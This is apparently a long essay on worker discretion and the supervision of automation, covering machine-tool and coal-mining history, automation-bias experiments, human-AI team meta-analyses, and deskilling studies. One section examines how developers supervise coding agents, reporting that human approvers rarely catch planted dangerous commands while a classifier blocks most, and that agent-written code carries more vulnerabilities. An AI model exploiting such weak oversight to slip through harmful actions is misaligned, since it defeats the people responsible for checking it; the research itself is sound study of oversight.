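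Noble also compared two factories that had the same types of computer-controlled machine in the late 1970s. At General Electric's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, managers did not let operators edit the programs, and a programming fault on a late shift could leave a machine idle until morning. At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, operators learned to program and routinely edited the programs, and a programmer approved each corrected version before it went into the library. The union there had a "data shop steward" who examined new systems for features that could monitor individual workers. Kongsberg had an unusually powerful union, even for Norway, so the comparison shows only that the same machines can support either arrangement.

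In a 1984 exchange in The New York Review of Books, the journalist James Fallows praised the history in Noble's later book on the subject but thought the book overstated its case where it implied that automation almost inevitably deskills people. B. Kuttner, who ran a tool-and-die company, argued that about 90% of numerically controlled machines were in job shops, mostly tiny firms where machinists had gained the planning work too. Fallows replied that plants with more than 100 employees had 60% of the equipment. Kuttner was probably wrong about where most of the machines were, but the 1990 survey supports his view of small shops.

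### Coal miners and sociotechnical design

While American engineers were automating machine tools, British coal miners found a way to mechanise without breaking up their work groups. Before mechanisation, small groups of miners did the whole job of getting coal. The "longwall" method replaced these groups with 40 or 50 men spread over three shifts, most of whom did a single task. Eric Trist, a researcher at the Tavistock Institute in London, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, examined how this affected the miners in *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting* (1951).

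Bamforth had also found a Yorkshire seam where miners ran mechanised work in self-governing groups that swapped roles and shifts. Trist (1981) recalls in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* that the divisional coal board stopped the research there and objected to any mention of the seam in the 1951 paper. The board wanted tighter managerial control and feared the shift in power.

In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues later compared two similar coal faces in neighbouring pits. On the conventional face, 14 groups each had their own task and pay. On the "composite" face, 41 men shared all the tasks and one pay packet, and decided among themselves who did what.

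| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on extra work outside the main tasks | 32% | Under 1% |
| Shifts missed through absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

On the conventional coal face, each group was careless about the problems it left for the next. The men who undercut the coal, for instance, were paid by the yard and did not mind leaving some of it for others to dig out.

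Trist and colleagues warn that they compared only one face of each kind. The composite team had also chosen its own members and had a different pay system, so shared tasks may explain only part of the gap. A second comparison helps because both teams were composite and had the same pay agreement and equipment. The men in one team mostly stuck to one task, while those in the other rotated freely. The rotating team's output was only two or three percentage points closer to its potential. But when the work got heavier, one-day absences doubled in the team that stuck to its tasks and hardly changed in the other.

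Sociotechnical design came from such studies. It treats the equipment and the work group as one system and tries to fit them together. Albert Cherns set out nine principles for it in 1976. The one most relevant to task-allocation software is minimal critical specification, which Mumford, in *Socio-Technical Design*, summarises as specifying no more than is essential. In a warehouse, the software might specify which items must leave, by when, and the heaviest load a cart may carry, but not the order in which a picker collects them. An employer could reply that the order is essential too, because pickers who choose freely may block each other in narrow aisles, and a trial could show whether they do. Cherns also wanted information to go first to the people who need it to act, so a picker would see her own pick rate before her supervisor did.

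Companies in several countries tried these ideas in the 1960s and 1970s, but Mumford reports that few projects had any long-term success. Managers thought bureaucracy was safer, and economic pressure in the 1980s ended many of the remaining projects. Allsop and Wray report in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working* that group autonomy in British mining survived new machinery and several changes to pay systems. Miners lost it when full automation brought surveillance systems that let managers see how they worked.

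### Cooley and Rosenbrock

Mike Cooley, an engineer and trade unionist at Lucas Aerospace, and Howard Rosenbrock, a control engineer in Manchester, wanted designers to start from the skill a worker already had, and called the results human-centred systems. Charles Billings, who used a similar phrase in aviation, started from the pilot's responsibility. Cooley's book *Architect or Bee?* (1980) takes its title from Marx's remark that even a bad architect, unlike a bee, imagines a structure before building it. Cooley feared that computers would leave engineers and craftsmen only carrying out work they had no part in conceiving.

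Rosenbrock pointed out that engineers would hate to see an expensive robot repeat one trivial movement all day and would redesign the process to use more of its abilities, yet they gave such jobs to people without hesitation. In the 1980s his group worked on a computer-controlled lathe that the machinist would program at the machine. The software did the calculations, and the machinist decided how to cut the metal. This design kept the main advantage of record-playback without its limits on complex shapes.

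A human-centred system of this kind has to build on skills that workers already have. Machinists had years of training, but many warehouse pickers start with only a few days, so a designer would have to give them chances to learn, for example by letting them correct stock records or work out why an aisle keeps clogging up.

### The demand-control model

In 1979 the American researcher Robert Karasek proposed a model of how demands and control at work together affect a worker's health and learning. Demands include pace, workload and conflicting instructions. He called control "decision latitude" and divided it into two parts. Decision authority is the worker's freedom to make decisions about her own work, which is close to what "discretion" has meant so far. Skill discretion is how much the job lets her use and develop a range of skills.

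High or low demands combined with high or low latitude give four types of job:

| | Low decision latitude | High decision latitude |
|---|---|---|
| High demands | High-strain: assembly-line worker, waiter | Active: surgeon, engineer |
| Low demands | Passive: night watchman | Low-strain: repair technician |

Karasek expected high-strain jobs to harm health the most and active jobs to teach the most. The scanner picker, with a countdown and no choices, has a high-strain job. The menu picker has more decision authority but hardly any more skill discretion, because choosing among three orders doesn't teach her much after the first week. A designer who looked only at total latitude could miss how little skill discretion she gained.

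Researchers disagree about whether latitude protects people from high demands or simply helps everyone about equally. The two views fit in one formula:

strain = aD − bL − cDL

where D is demands, L is latitude, and a, b and c are zero or positive. An extra unit of latitude reduces strain by b + cD. If c is zero, latitude helps equally in a quiet week and before Christmas. If c is positive, it helps most when work is busiest. A 2010 review by Jan Häusser and colleagues, *Ten Years On*, found much better support for separate effects of demands and latitude than for the protective effect. An employer therefore shouldn't assume that a menu of orders will make a punishing pace harmless. Surveys have since measured decision latitude among workers under algorithmic management.

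### What software does to a worker's planning

Karasek's model measures how much latitude people have, while action regulation theory, which comes mainly from German work psychology, describes what they do with it. People form a goal, plan how to reach it, act while monitoring progress, and learn from feedback. They regulate their actions at three levels: they make some movements automatically, such as reaching for a box; they adjust familiar routines, such as a well-known route, to the situation; and they think consciously about new problems. In this theory, a task is complete if it includes the whole sequence from goal to feedback and uses all three levels.

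A picker might have a paper list of twelve items and the goal of filling the order before the lorry leaves. She plans to collect the heavy items first so that they go at the bottom of the cart. When she sees a pallet blocking an aisle, she changes her route. At the end she can see whether the plan worked, and next time she avoids that aisle at noon.

With the scanner, the software sets her goal one item at a time and leaves her nothing to plan. She still has to walk and reach, but these require little conscious thought. The scanner also tracks her progress. In the warehouses that Röttgen and colleagues describe, it shows her performance as a percentage of a target, but not which data went into the figure or how to improve it. If a blocked aisle slows her, the percentage falls without showing the cause, so she learns little from it.

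Röttgen and colleagues expect that the more of the sequence of tasks the software controls, the less autonomy, problem-solving and predictability workers will have, and the more time pressure they will face. Assembly-line work is also repetitive, but the worker knows what is coming, whereas the software can change a picker's next task at any moment. Röttgen and colleagues also expect workers to benefit from fewer interruptions and less uncertainty about what to do. However, they warn that workers may begin "working for data", concentrating on what the system measures at the expense of what seems important to them.

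Röttgen and colleagues derived these predictions from the theory and from mostly qualitative studies of ride-hailing, food delivery and warehouses. These jobs are among the most tightly controlled, so the effects may be weaker elsewhere. The theory also assumes that planning is good for people, but some pickers may prefer to leave the planning to the scanner while they think about something else.

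### Five design principles to test

These theories support five principles for designing task-allocation software. Each is a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

1. **Offer choices.** Let pickers choose among orders that differ in distance, weight and height, and refuse them all without a penalty. They should report more decision authority than pickers who receive the same mix of orders by assignment, with no loss of output. If they report no difference, the menu is probably offering pseudo-options. Field experiments have tested versions of this.
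2. **Explain assignments.** Show the reason for each task and the next few tasks. To test this, researchers could plant a few faulty assignments, such as a load that is too heavy for the cart. Pickers who see reasons should catch more of them. If they don't, the explanations are not helping them understand the plan.
3. **Keep whole tasks together.** Have one picker take an order from the first item to the packed box. The coal studies suggest that she will leave fewer problems for others, because she would have to deal with them herself. The test should compare total labour time, including repacking and returns, since extra walking could cancel out the gain.
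4. **Let workers set the pace within bounds.** Replace the countdown for each item with a minimum and maximum output for the shift. At equal output, pickers should report less strain and have fewer injuries. A trial that covers both quiet and peak weeks would also show whether control over pace helps more when demands are high.
5. **Give workers a say in the system's objectives.** Let elected pickers propose how much weight the software gives to speed, physical load and walking distance, as the union at Kongsberg had a say in new systems. The records should show that some proposals changed the settings and that the assignments changed as a result. If a year of proposals changes nothing, the pickers have no real authority over the objectives.

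## Experiments on people who supervise automation

A supervisor can have the authority to overrule an automated system and still be unable to do it. She may not notice a problem, or she may notice it but no longer know what to do. Experimenters can tell these cases apart by putting someone in charge of an automated system and deliberately making it fail.

### Taking over after a failure

Several of these experiments measure situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what comes next. A common method is to freeze a simulation at a random moment and ask the person what was on the screen, what it meant and what was about to happen.

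Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. Some people only received recommendations, some could veto the program's choice, and some watched it decide alone. Then the program failed and they had to decide for themselves. Decisions took longer where situation awareness was low, and how much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris think passivity caused most of this loss. Someone who watches a program choose a route has no need to work out why it is better than another, so she hasn't worked it out when the program stops. The experiment measured delays on a laboratory task, not how often such delays would cause an accident.

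Performance also depends on which part of the task the computer takes over. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, had 30 students eliminate coloured boxes that moved towards the centre of a screen. There were always too many boxes, so the students needed a strategy. Ten designs divided the work differently between student and computer, and in some trials students had to do everything themselves for a minute at a time. Students eliminated the most boxes when they made the decisions and the computer helped carry them out, and fewer when they and the computer developed strategies jointly. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which used a similar task, people recovered from failures less well when the automation had been carrying out the task for them.

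Professionals showed a similar effect in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), an experiment with 12 pilots. In one condition, the computer found and identified a target and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. In another, the computer also made that decision. The pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task when they kept the final decision.

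Individual experiments of this kind are small, and their results often conflict. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 of them in a meta-analysis. Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so the team ranked the designs in each one from least to most automated and checked whether performance rose or fell as automation increased. Their measure ranges from −1, if performance worsened with every increase in automation, to +1, if it improved with every increase.

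| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people felt it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore improved performance when the automation worked but worsened it when the automation failed. Onnasch and her co-authors found no middle level that avoided this trade-off, although earlier researchers had often recommended one. The trade-off seemed to get much worse when software went from analysing a situation to selecting what to do about it. In the six experiments that included this change, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down.

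Of the two warehouse designs, only the scanner crosses that line, though the menu comes close. The menu pickers ought to cope better if the software went down. But the −0.90 rests on little evidence. Only two of those six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from members of the team that did the meta-analysis. One was Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch's *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012). The overall trade-off has broader support, although most of the 18 experiments used students.

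Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the choice of experiments in the meta-analysis was sensible but doubt that such data can predict performance in a complex plant. In 2020 they reported no such trade-off among licensed nuclear operators in a realistic simulator. Those operators had long training, colleagues and written procedures, any of which might have protected them from it. A warehouse supervisor with two days' training has less protection, so the student experiments may be a better guide to his performance.

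### Missing what the system misses and following bad advice

Automation that keeps running while making mistakes is harder to supervise than automation that breaks down completely, because a complete breakdown is easy to notice. Researchers distinguish two errors that people make with automation that is running but faulty. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system failed to report it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the system without checking it against other information, or even when other information contradicts it. Both are forms of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated cue without checking it enough.

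The founding experiment, by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, drew attention outside psychology. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said it should cause alarm about cockpit design. Skitka describes the experiment in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students did a simplified flying task with a joystick, a map and four gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

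| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events on which the aid was wrong | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the automated aid missed about 40% of the events that it failed to flag, while students without the aid missed 3% of those events. Students with the aid also followed, on average, about two-thirds of its six wrong instructions, even though they had accurate gauges in front of them. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

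The bottom row shows that the aid prevented more errors than it caused, so anyone counting only total errors would have kept it. If the students had kept relying on it in the same way, it would have stopped reducing total errors once it failed on about one event in five. They would probably have relied on it less as it failed more often.

On average, the students underestimated the aid's reliability, so excessive trust does not seem to explain their errors. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events, but it actually announced 94%. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for a task tended to make more errors, which suggests that supervisors can doubt a system and still leave the monitoring to it.

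These students were earning course credit and had nothing to lose. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline pilots, whose work carries much higher stakes, in simulated flights with automated cockpits. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This was an after-the-fact comparison, so careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots also tended to remember seeing confirming signals that had not been there. A supervisor who is asked why she approved something may therefore give a wrong answer that she believes is true.

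Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and found complacency in both experts and novices. It appeared when other tasks competed for people's attention, and practice alone did not eliminate it.

Recent experiments show that bad advice can strongly affect doctors' judgment. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected by the errors, scoring 82% and 46%. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate from a real product, so the results show how radiologists respond to an error but are weak evidence of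 how often patients would be harmed.

In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-4o, a large language model. All had taken 20 hours of training in using AI. Half the doctors saw advice without errors and scored about 85%. The others saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases and scored about 73%. Since everyone had advice, the trial did not measure how either group would have done without it.

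Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn against calling all of this "over-reliance", because the word suggests that the supervisor is lazy and that she is the one who needs correcting. If a system that marks suspicious areas on scans catches most cancers, an unmarked scan is less likely to contain one, and a radiologist with fifty more to read is right to spend less time on it. She will still miss some of the cancers that the system missed. Telling her to be more careful doesn't help much unless she also gets more time.

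### When a person and an AI beat the better of the two

All these studies compare people with and without automation. An employer deciding whether to keep a person checking the automation also needs to know how well it would perform alone. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

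On average, people working with an AI did better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 standard deviations when people alone were more accurate than the AI, while adding the person produced a loss of 0.54 when the AI was more accurate.

A plausible explanation is that a person and an AI together do better than the better of the two alone only if the person can tell which cases to leave to the AI. Someone who knows the task better than the AI can usually see when its answer is silly, but someone who knows it less well will reject some good answers and accept some bad ones. As the veto calculation showed, the rejected good answers add up quickly. Combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating things such as text or images. They seemed to gain on creative tasks, but only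 about a tenth of the results came from those tasks, and the gain could have been due to chance.

The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, when AI systems were far weaker than they are today. Stronger AI does not by itself change the reasoning, because it increases the number of tasks that AI does better than people, and human checks did the most harm on tasks of that kind.

A 2025 trial by Selin Everett and colleagues fits this pattern, although its design gave doctors a better chance. Seventy clinicians diagnosed written cases. Some used conventional resources, and others worked with a language model that produced its own assessment, compared it with theirs and set out the disagreements. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources and 82% to 85% with the model. The model alone scored 90%, though its lead over the assisted clinicians could have been due to chance. The AI clearly improved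 the clinicians' scores, but there was no sign that adding clinicians improved on the model alone. The trial probably understates what doctors add, because written cases leave out what a doctor learns by examining and talking to a patient.

A warehouse picker who sees a spill in the aisle has information that her software lacks, as does a doctor at the bedside. Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis gave the person and the AI the same or nearly the same information, which removes the best reason for having a person there.

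### Which remedies worked

Designers most often propose having the AI explain its answers. Vaccaro and her co-authors found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. A 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues suggests why. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found an exception in 2023, using mazes. When a maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer quick to check, people accepted fewer wrong answers. Explanations can differ in how easy they are to check. A picker can check "This order is closest to you" by looking up, but she can't check "This order maximises throughput" that way.

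Another remedy makes people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two other designs, which made people wait for the advice or ask for it, with 199 online participants who chose ingredient swaps to cut the carbohydrates in a meal. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when the AI's answers were just explained to them. But they liked the designs less, and the designs helped mainly people who enjoy effortful thinking. In Everett's trial, half of the clinicians with the model gave their own diagnosis first and the others saw the model's first, and the order made no significant difference to accuracy. Another drawback is that the AI saves a radiologist no time if she must read every scan fully before seeing its advice.

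Adaptive automation moves a task back and forth between person and machine. In 1996 Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy had people fly a simulator while an automated system monitored the engines. For the first 40 minutes everyone was poor at noticing when the system failed. Some of them then monitored the engines by hand for ten minutes before the automation resumed. Afterwards they caught significantly more failures than people whose automation had run throughout. This supports Bainbridge's advice that operators should run a process by hand for part of each shift, but only over a session of an hour and a half, which was too short to show how often the manual periods would have to recur.

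Training has mixed results, which depend heavily on what it covers. In a second experiment, Skitka gave 144 students the same flying task, working alone or in pairs. Some learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, others learned that they had to, and others heard an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. For half the students, the word "Verify" also appeared beside each instruction.

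- The students who had learned about the two errors followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training.
- Telling students that they must verify had no reliable effect, and neither did the word on the screen.
- A second person did not help either, though the co-pilots had multiplication problems to do as well as monitoring.
- Nothing reduced omission errors.

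The remedies on this list that failed, such as a second signature or a warning label, are the easy ones that an organisation is most likely to try. Describing the errors was also easy and did help, but students who knew all about commission errors still made nearly half of the ones they could have made.

Letting people experience an aid's failures may work better than telling them about those failures. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with a decision aid. Those who saw the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly. But the group was small, and more checking takes more time. As with the other remedies, the experiments were too short to show whether the effect would last through six months of using an aid that is nearly always right.

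### Supervising coding agents in 2026

Software developers who use coding agents now do a version of this experiment every working day. A coding agent is an AI program that writes code and acts on the developer's computer, for instance by deleting files or installing software. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally prompted the user to approve each command and each file change, so every user had formal authority over every step.

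Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. Users also began a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that skips them. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem "approval fatigue".

If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect supervisor will approve 99.9% of commands, so an approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that anyone is careless. To find out whether people are checking, experimenters have to plant a dangerous command and see whether supervisors approve it.

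In a study that a research vendor ran for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers approved or refused a series of requests. At some point in each session, the text of one request changed to a plainly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a classifier (a program that sorts actions into allowed and forbidden) does the checking, blocked 89% of the same commands.

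The testers caught six of the commands that the classifier let through. Requiring both checks would therefore have stopped 89.6% instead of 89%, but with all the interruptions. This is an extreme case of Vaccaro's result, since the human check added almost nothing to a better automatic one.

Anthropic was testing its own product and wanted to make auto mode the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment where none of their own code was at risk, so a developer protecting her own database might well read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more alert than usual. The article also omits the rate at which the classifier blocked safe commands, which is needed for the full veto calculation. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

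People supervise an agent differently as they gain experience with it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, a share that roughly doubled by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session in the last months of 2025, while the agent got better at their hardest tasks.

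One reading of these figures is that people learn to supervise better. They stop approving trivial steps, watch the work as a whole, and step in when it goes wrong. Several other findings support this:

- Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent proposed, compared with 3% of its requests for permission.
- In the survey for *Hedwig* (2026), a system that adjusts how much freedom an agent gets, 11 of 21 experienced users preferred check-ins at key milestones.
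- *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions, found that users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, even when they left all the code-writing to the agent.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives the interruptions less weight, pointing out that experienced users do not step in much more often. Some of the extra interruptions may also just replace refusals, because a user who approves each step can stop the agent by saying no, while a user who has turned off the requests can stop it only by interrupting. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been different from the start.

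A survey of 203 developers gives stronger evidence against the view that developers target their supervision. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked how often developers approved seven kinds of agent action without close review, from reading secret files to running destructive commands. Of all respondents, 64% often did so for at least one kind. Developers who gave agents more freedom reviewed the remaining requests less closely and used no more safeguards than other developers, whereas targeted supervision would have meant closer review or more safeguards.

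Knowing about the dangers did not seem to help either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more unreviewed approvals than other developers for six of the seven kinds of action. These habits are self-reported, and heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more without review. However, the gap between developers who had heard of a problem and those who hadn't remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents.

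The two sides may be describing different kinds of supervision. In the same survey, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task, and only 34% because it was about to run something risky. Developers seem to check actively whether the agent is building the right thing, but they are much worse at catching rare, harmful actions, as Skitka's students were with events that nobody announced. *SWE-chat* found a similar pattern. Users pushed back equally often however much they delegated, yet code they left entirely to the agent introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per thousand lines, compared with 0.15 for code that users and the agent wrote together and 0.12 for code that people wrote alone. Users chose how much to delegate, so differences between projects may also have contributed to the gap.

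If so, a developer has real authority when she approves a plan, but mostly formal authority by the time she approves the two-hundredth command. A warehouse supervisor would do better to review the rules for assigning a shift's work than to approve assignments one by one. For rare dangers, the results favour actions that people can undo and automatic blocks, as long as someone tests the blocks.

Developers in the survey who inspected diffs, the line-by-line displays of changes to the code, were less likely to wave through destructive commands or access to sensitive files. They may simply be careful people, but a diff also gives a supervisor something concrete to check quickly, as the helpful explanations did in the maze experiment. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more freedom, more than half of the answers were requests for firm limits on agents,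 visible actions or a way to reverse what the agents had done.

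## Studies of human skill before and after automation

A developer who reviews a diff can catch a mistake only if she understands the code, and most developers learned to understand code by writing it. If an agent writes the code instead, she may slowly lose the ability to check it, and a colleague who joined this year may never develop that ability.

People use the word "deskilling" for three effects, which can all occur in the same warehouse. A picker who planned her own routes for ten years may get worse at it after two years with a scanner. A newcomer who has only ever used the scanner may never learn to plan a route. A picker who can still plan routes well may have a job that no longer requires it. Braverman's deskilling thesis was mainly about this third effect. To detect the first two, researchers have to test people without the machine.

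*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines what such a test should measure. In simplified form, the effect of automation on a person's skill is

λ = U₁ − U₀

where U₁ is how well she now does the task unaided, and U₀ is how well she would now do it unaided if she had never had the automation. A negative λ means deskilling and a positive one means she has learned from the machine. Nobody can observe U₀, because the same person can't both use a system for a year and not use it. Every study therefore needs a stand-in for U₀, and most disputes about these studies are about how good the stand-in is.

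### Airline pilots without their automation

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots fly a simulator at NASA with different amounts of automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. All had trained thoroughly in flying by raw instruments, but only two still practised it even occasionally.

The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact. While descending towards the airport, they strayed more than 300 feet from 10% of their assigned altitudes when they flew by hand and from 2% on autopilot, a difference that could have been due to chance. In one phase, when they abandoned a landing and climbed away, they had more trouble with partial automation than with none. They missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds when a display showed them how to steer and the throttle was automatic, and 2 of 32 when they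 did everything themselves.

The pilots did much worse at the mental work. Without the flight computer, they had to navigate by radio beacons and charts, a skill none of them still practised. Only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and the abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misplaced the point for giving up the landing by two nautical miles or more, and three descended below the permitted minimum height. The pilots could still operate the radio equipment, but they made mistakes because they lost track of where they were and what the chart required next.

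The experimenters also disabled the warning system and made instruments fail. Nearly every pilot said aloud that something was wrong, but many did not work out what. When one altimeter lagged, five pilots never checked it against the others in the cockpit, and all five left their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 pilots relied on the false readings until the stall warning went off, and half of the pilots set off the stall warning four or more times.

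Casner and colleagues asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The team suggested that pilots keep their mental skills if they follow along while the computer navigates. But the study had only 16 pilots, and it is just as possible that inattentive people make more mistakes whatever they did on earlier flights.

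This study has no stand-in for U₀, because nobody had tested these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft or tested similar pilots who had stayed on older ones. Forgetting explains the navigation errors well, since all 16 pilots had once trained in navigation. It explains the failed diagnoses less well, because three of the 16 did not report much early training in puzzling instrument readings. In a 1971 experiment on forgetting, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up, but their memory for procedures had deteriorated significantly. This study's simulator sessions also exaggerate the danger somewhat, because the copilot worked for the experimenters and had orders not to point out problems.

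Bainbridge predicted that operators would lose the skills needed to take over from automation, and these results suggest that they lose planning and diagnostic skills long before manual ones. A warehouse picker directed by a scanner would likewise lose her planning skills first.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The AI was on some days and off on others, so the team could compare 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The same 19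 doctors, who had an average of 28 years of experience, did both sets.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, ran a trial in Norway with 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Here are both sets of results:

| Share of colonoscopies in which doctors found something | Before AI | With AI on | Without AI, after using it |
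|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish fall of six percentage points was statistically significant, and remained so after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the stand-in for U₀ is the doctors' own earlier performance, and other things changed that winter. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, nearly twice as many as before. Busier doctors may have spent less time searching, which they do while withdrawing the camera, but nobody recorded withdrawal times. The centres with the highest detection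 rates at the start also fell the most, which would be expected if their early success was partly luck.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several of these objections and adds that the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not fall, which it argues is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. That seems a little too strong, because a doctor who searches less carefully would probably miss small growths first. The middle column of the table gives a better reason for doubt, because it shows that even with the AI on, the Polish doctors found adenomas less often than they had before they got it. Either the AI could not make up for the skill they had lost by using it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. In reply to critics, Budzyń and two co-authors described the study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to settle whether the effect is real.

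If the decline is real, it may have happened because doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off, as Budzyń and colleagues suggest. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people's eyes moved less while AI was helping. A habit like that might reverse quickly. Doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like.

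The Norwegian trial found no significant change in either group after the AI was removed. Among the experienced doctors, the estimated odds of finding a polyp fell by 7%, with a margin of error from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. A loss as large as the Polish estimate (31%) is therefore unlikely for them, but a smaller one remains plausible. Their results may also be weak evidence about dependence, since the AI had not helped them when it was on. For the less experienced doctors, an average of 17 months passed between the first and last phases, and what they learned in that time could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase.

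Pedersen and colleagues attribute the difference between the two results to timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days during the measurement period, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any slackening on their part may have worn off. A Japanese study counts against this explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers three years at a hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms. Doctors there also switched between working with and without AI, yet their detection without it did not decline. According to an *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 doctors, and those who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving without AI. The study had no group that never used AI, so these doctors might have improved just as much if the hospital had never bought it.

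Together, these studies suggest that a large and lasting loss of detection skill is unlikely. Doctors may still slacken temporarily on days without AI, and a trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI could test for this.

### Programmers who learn with an AI

Random assignment gives a much better stand-in for U₀. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio. A randomly chosen half could ask a chatbot, GPT-4o, which was able to produce the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

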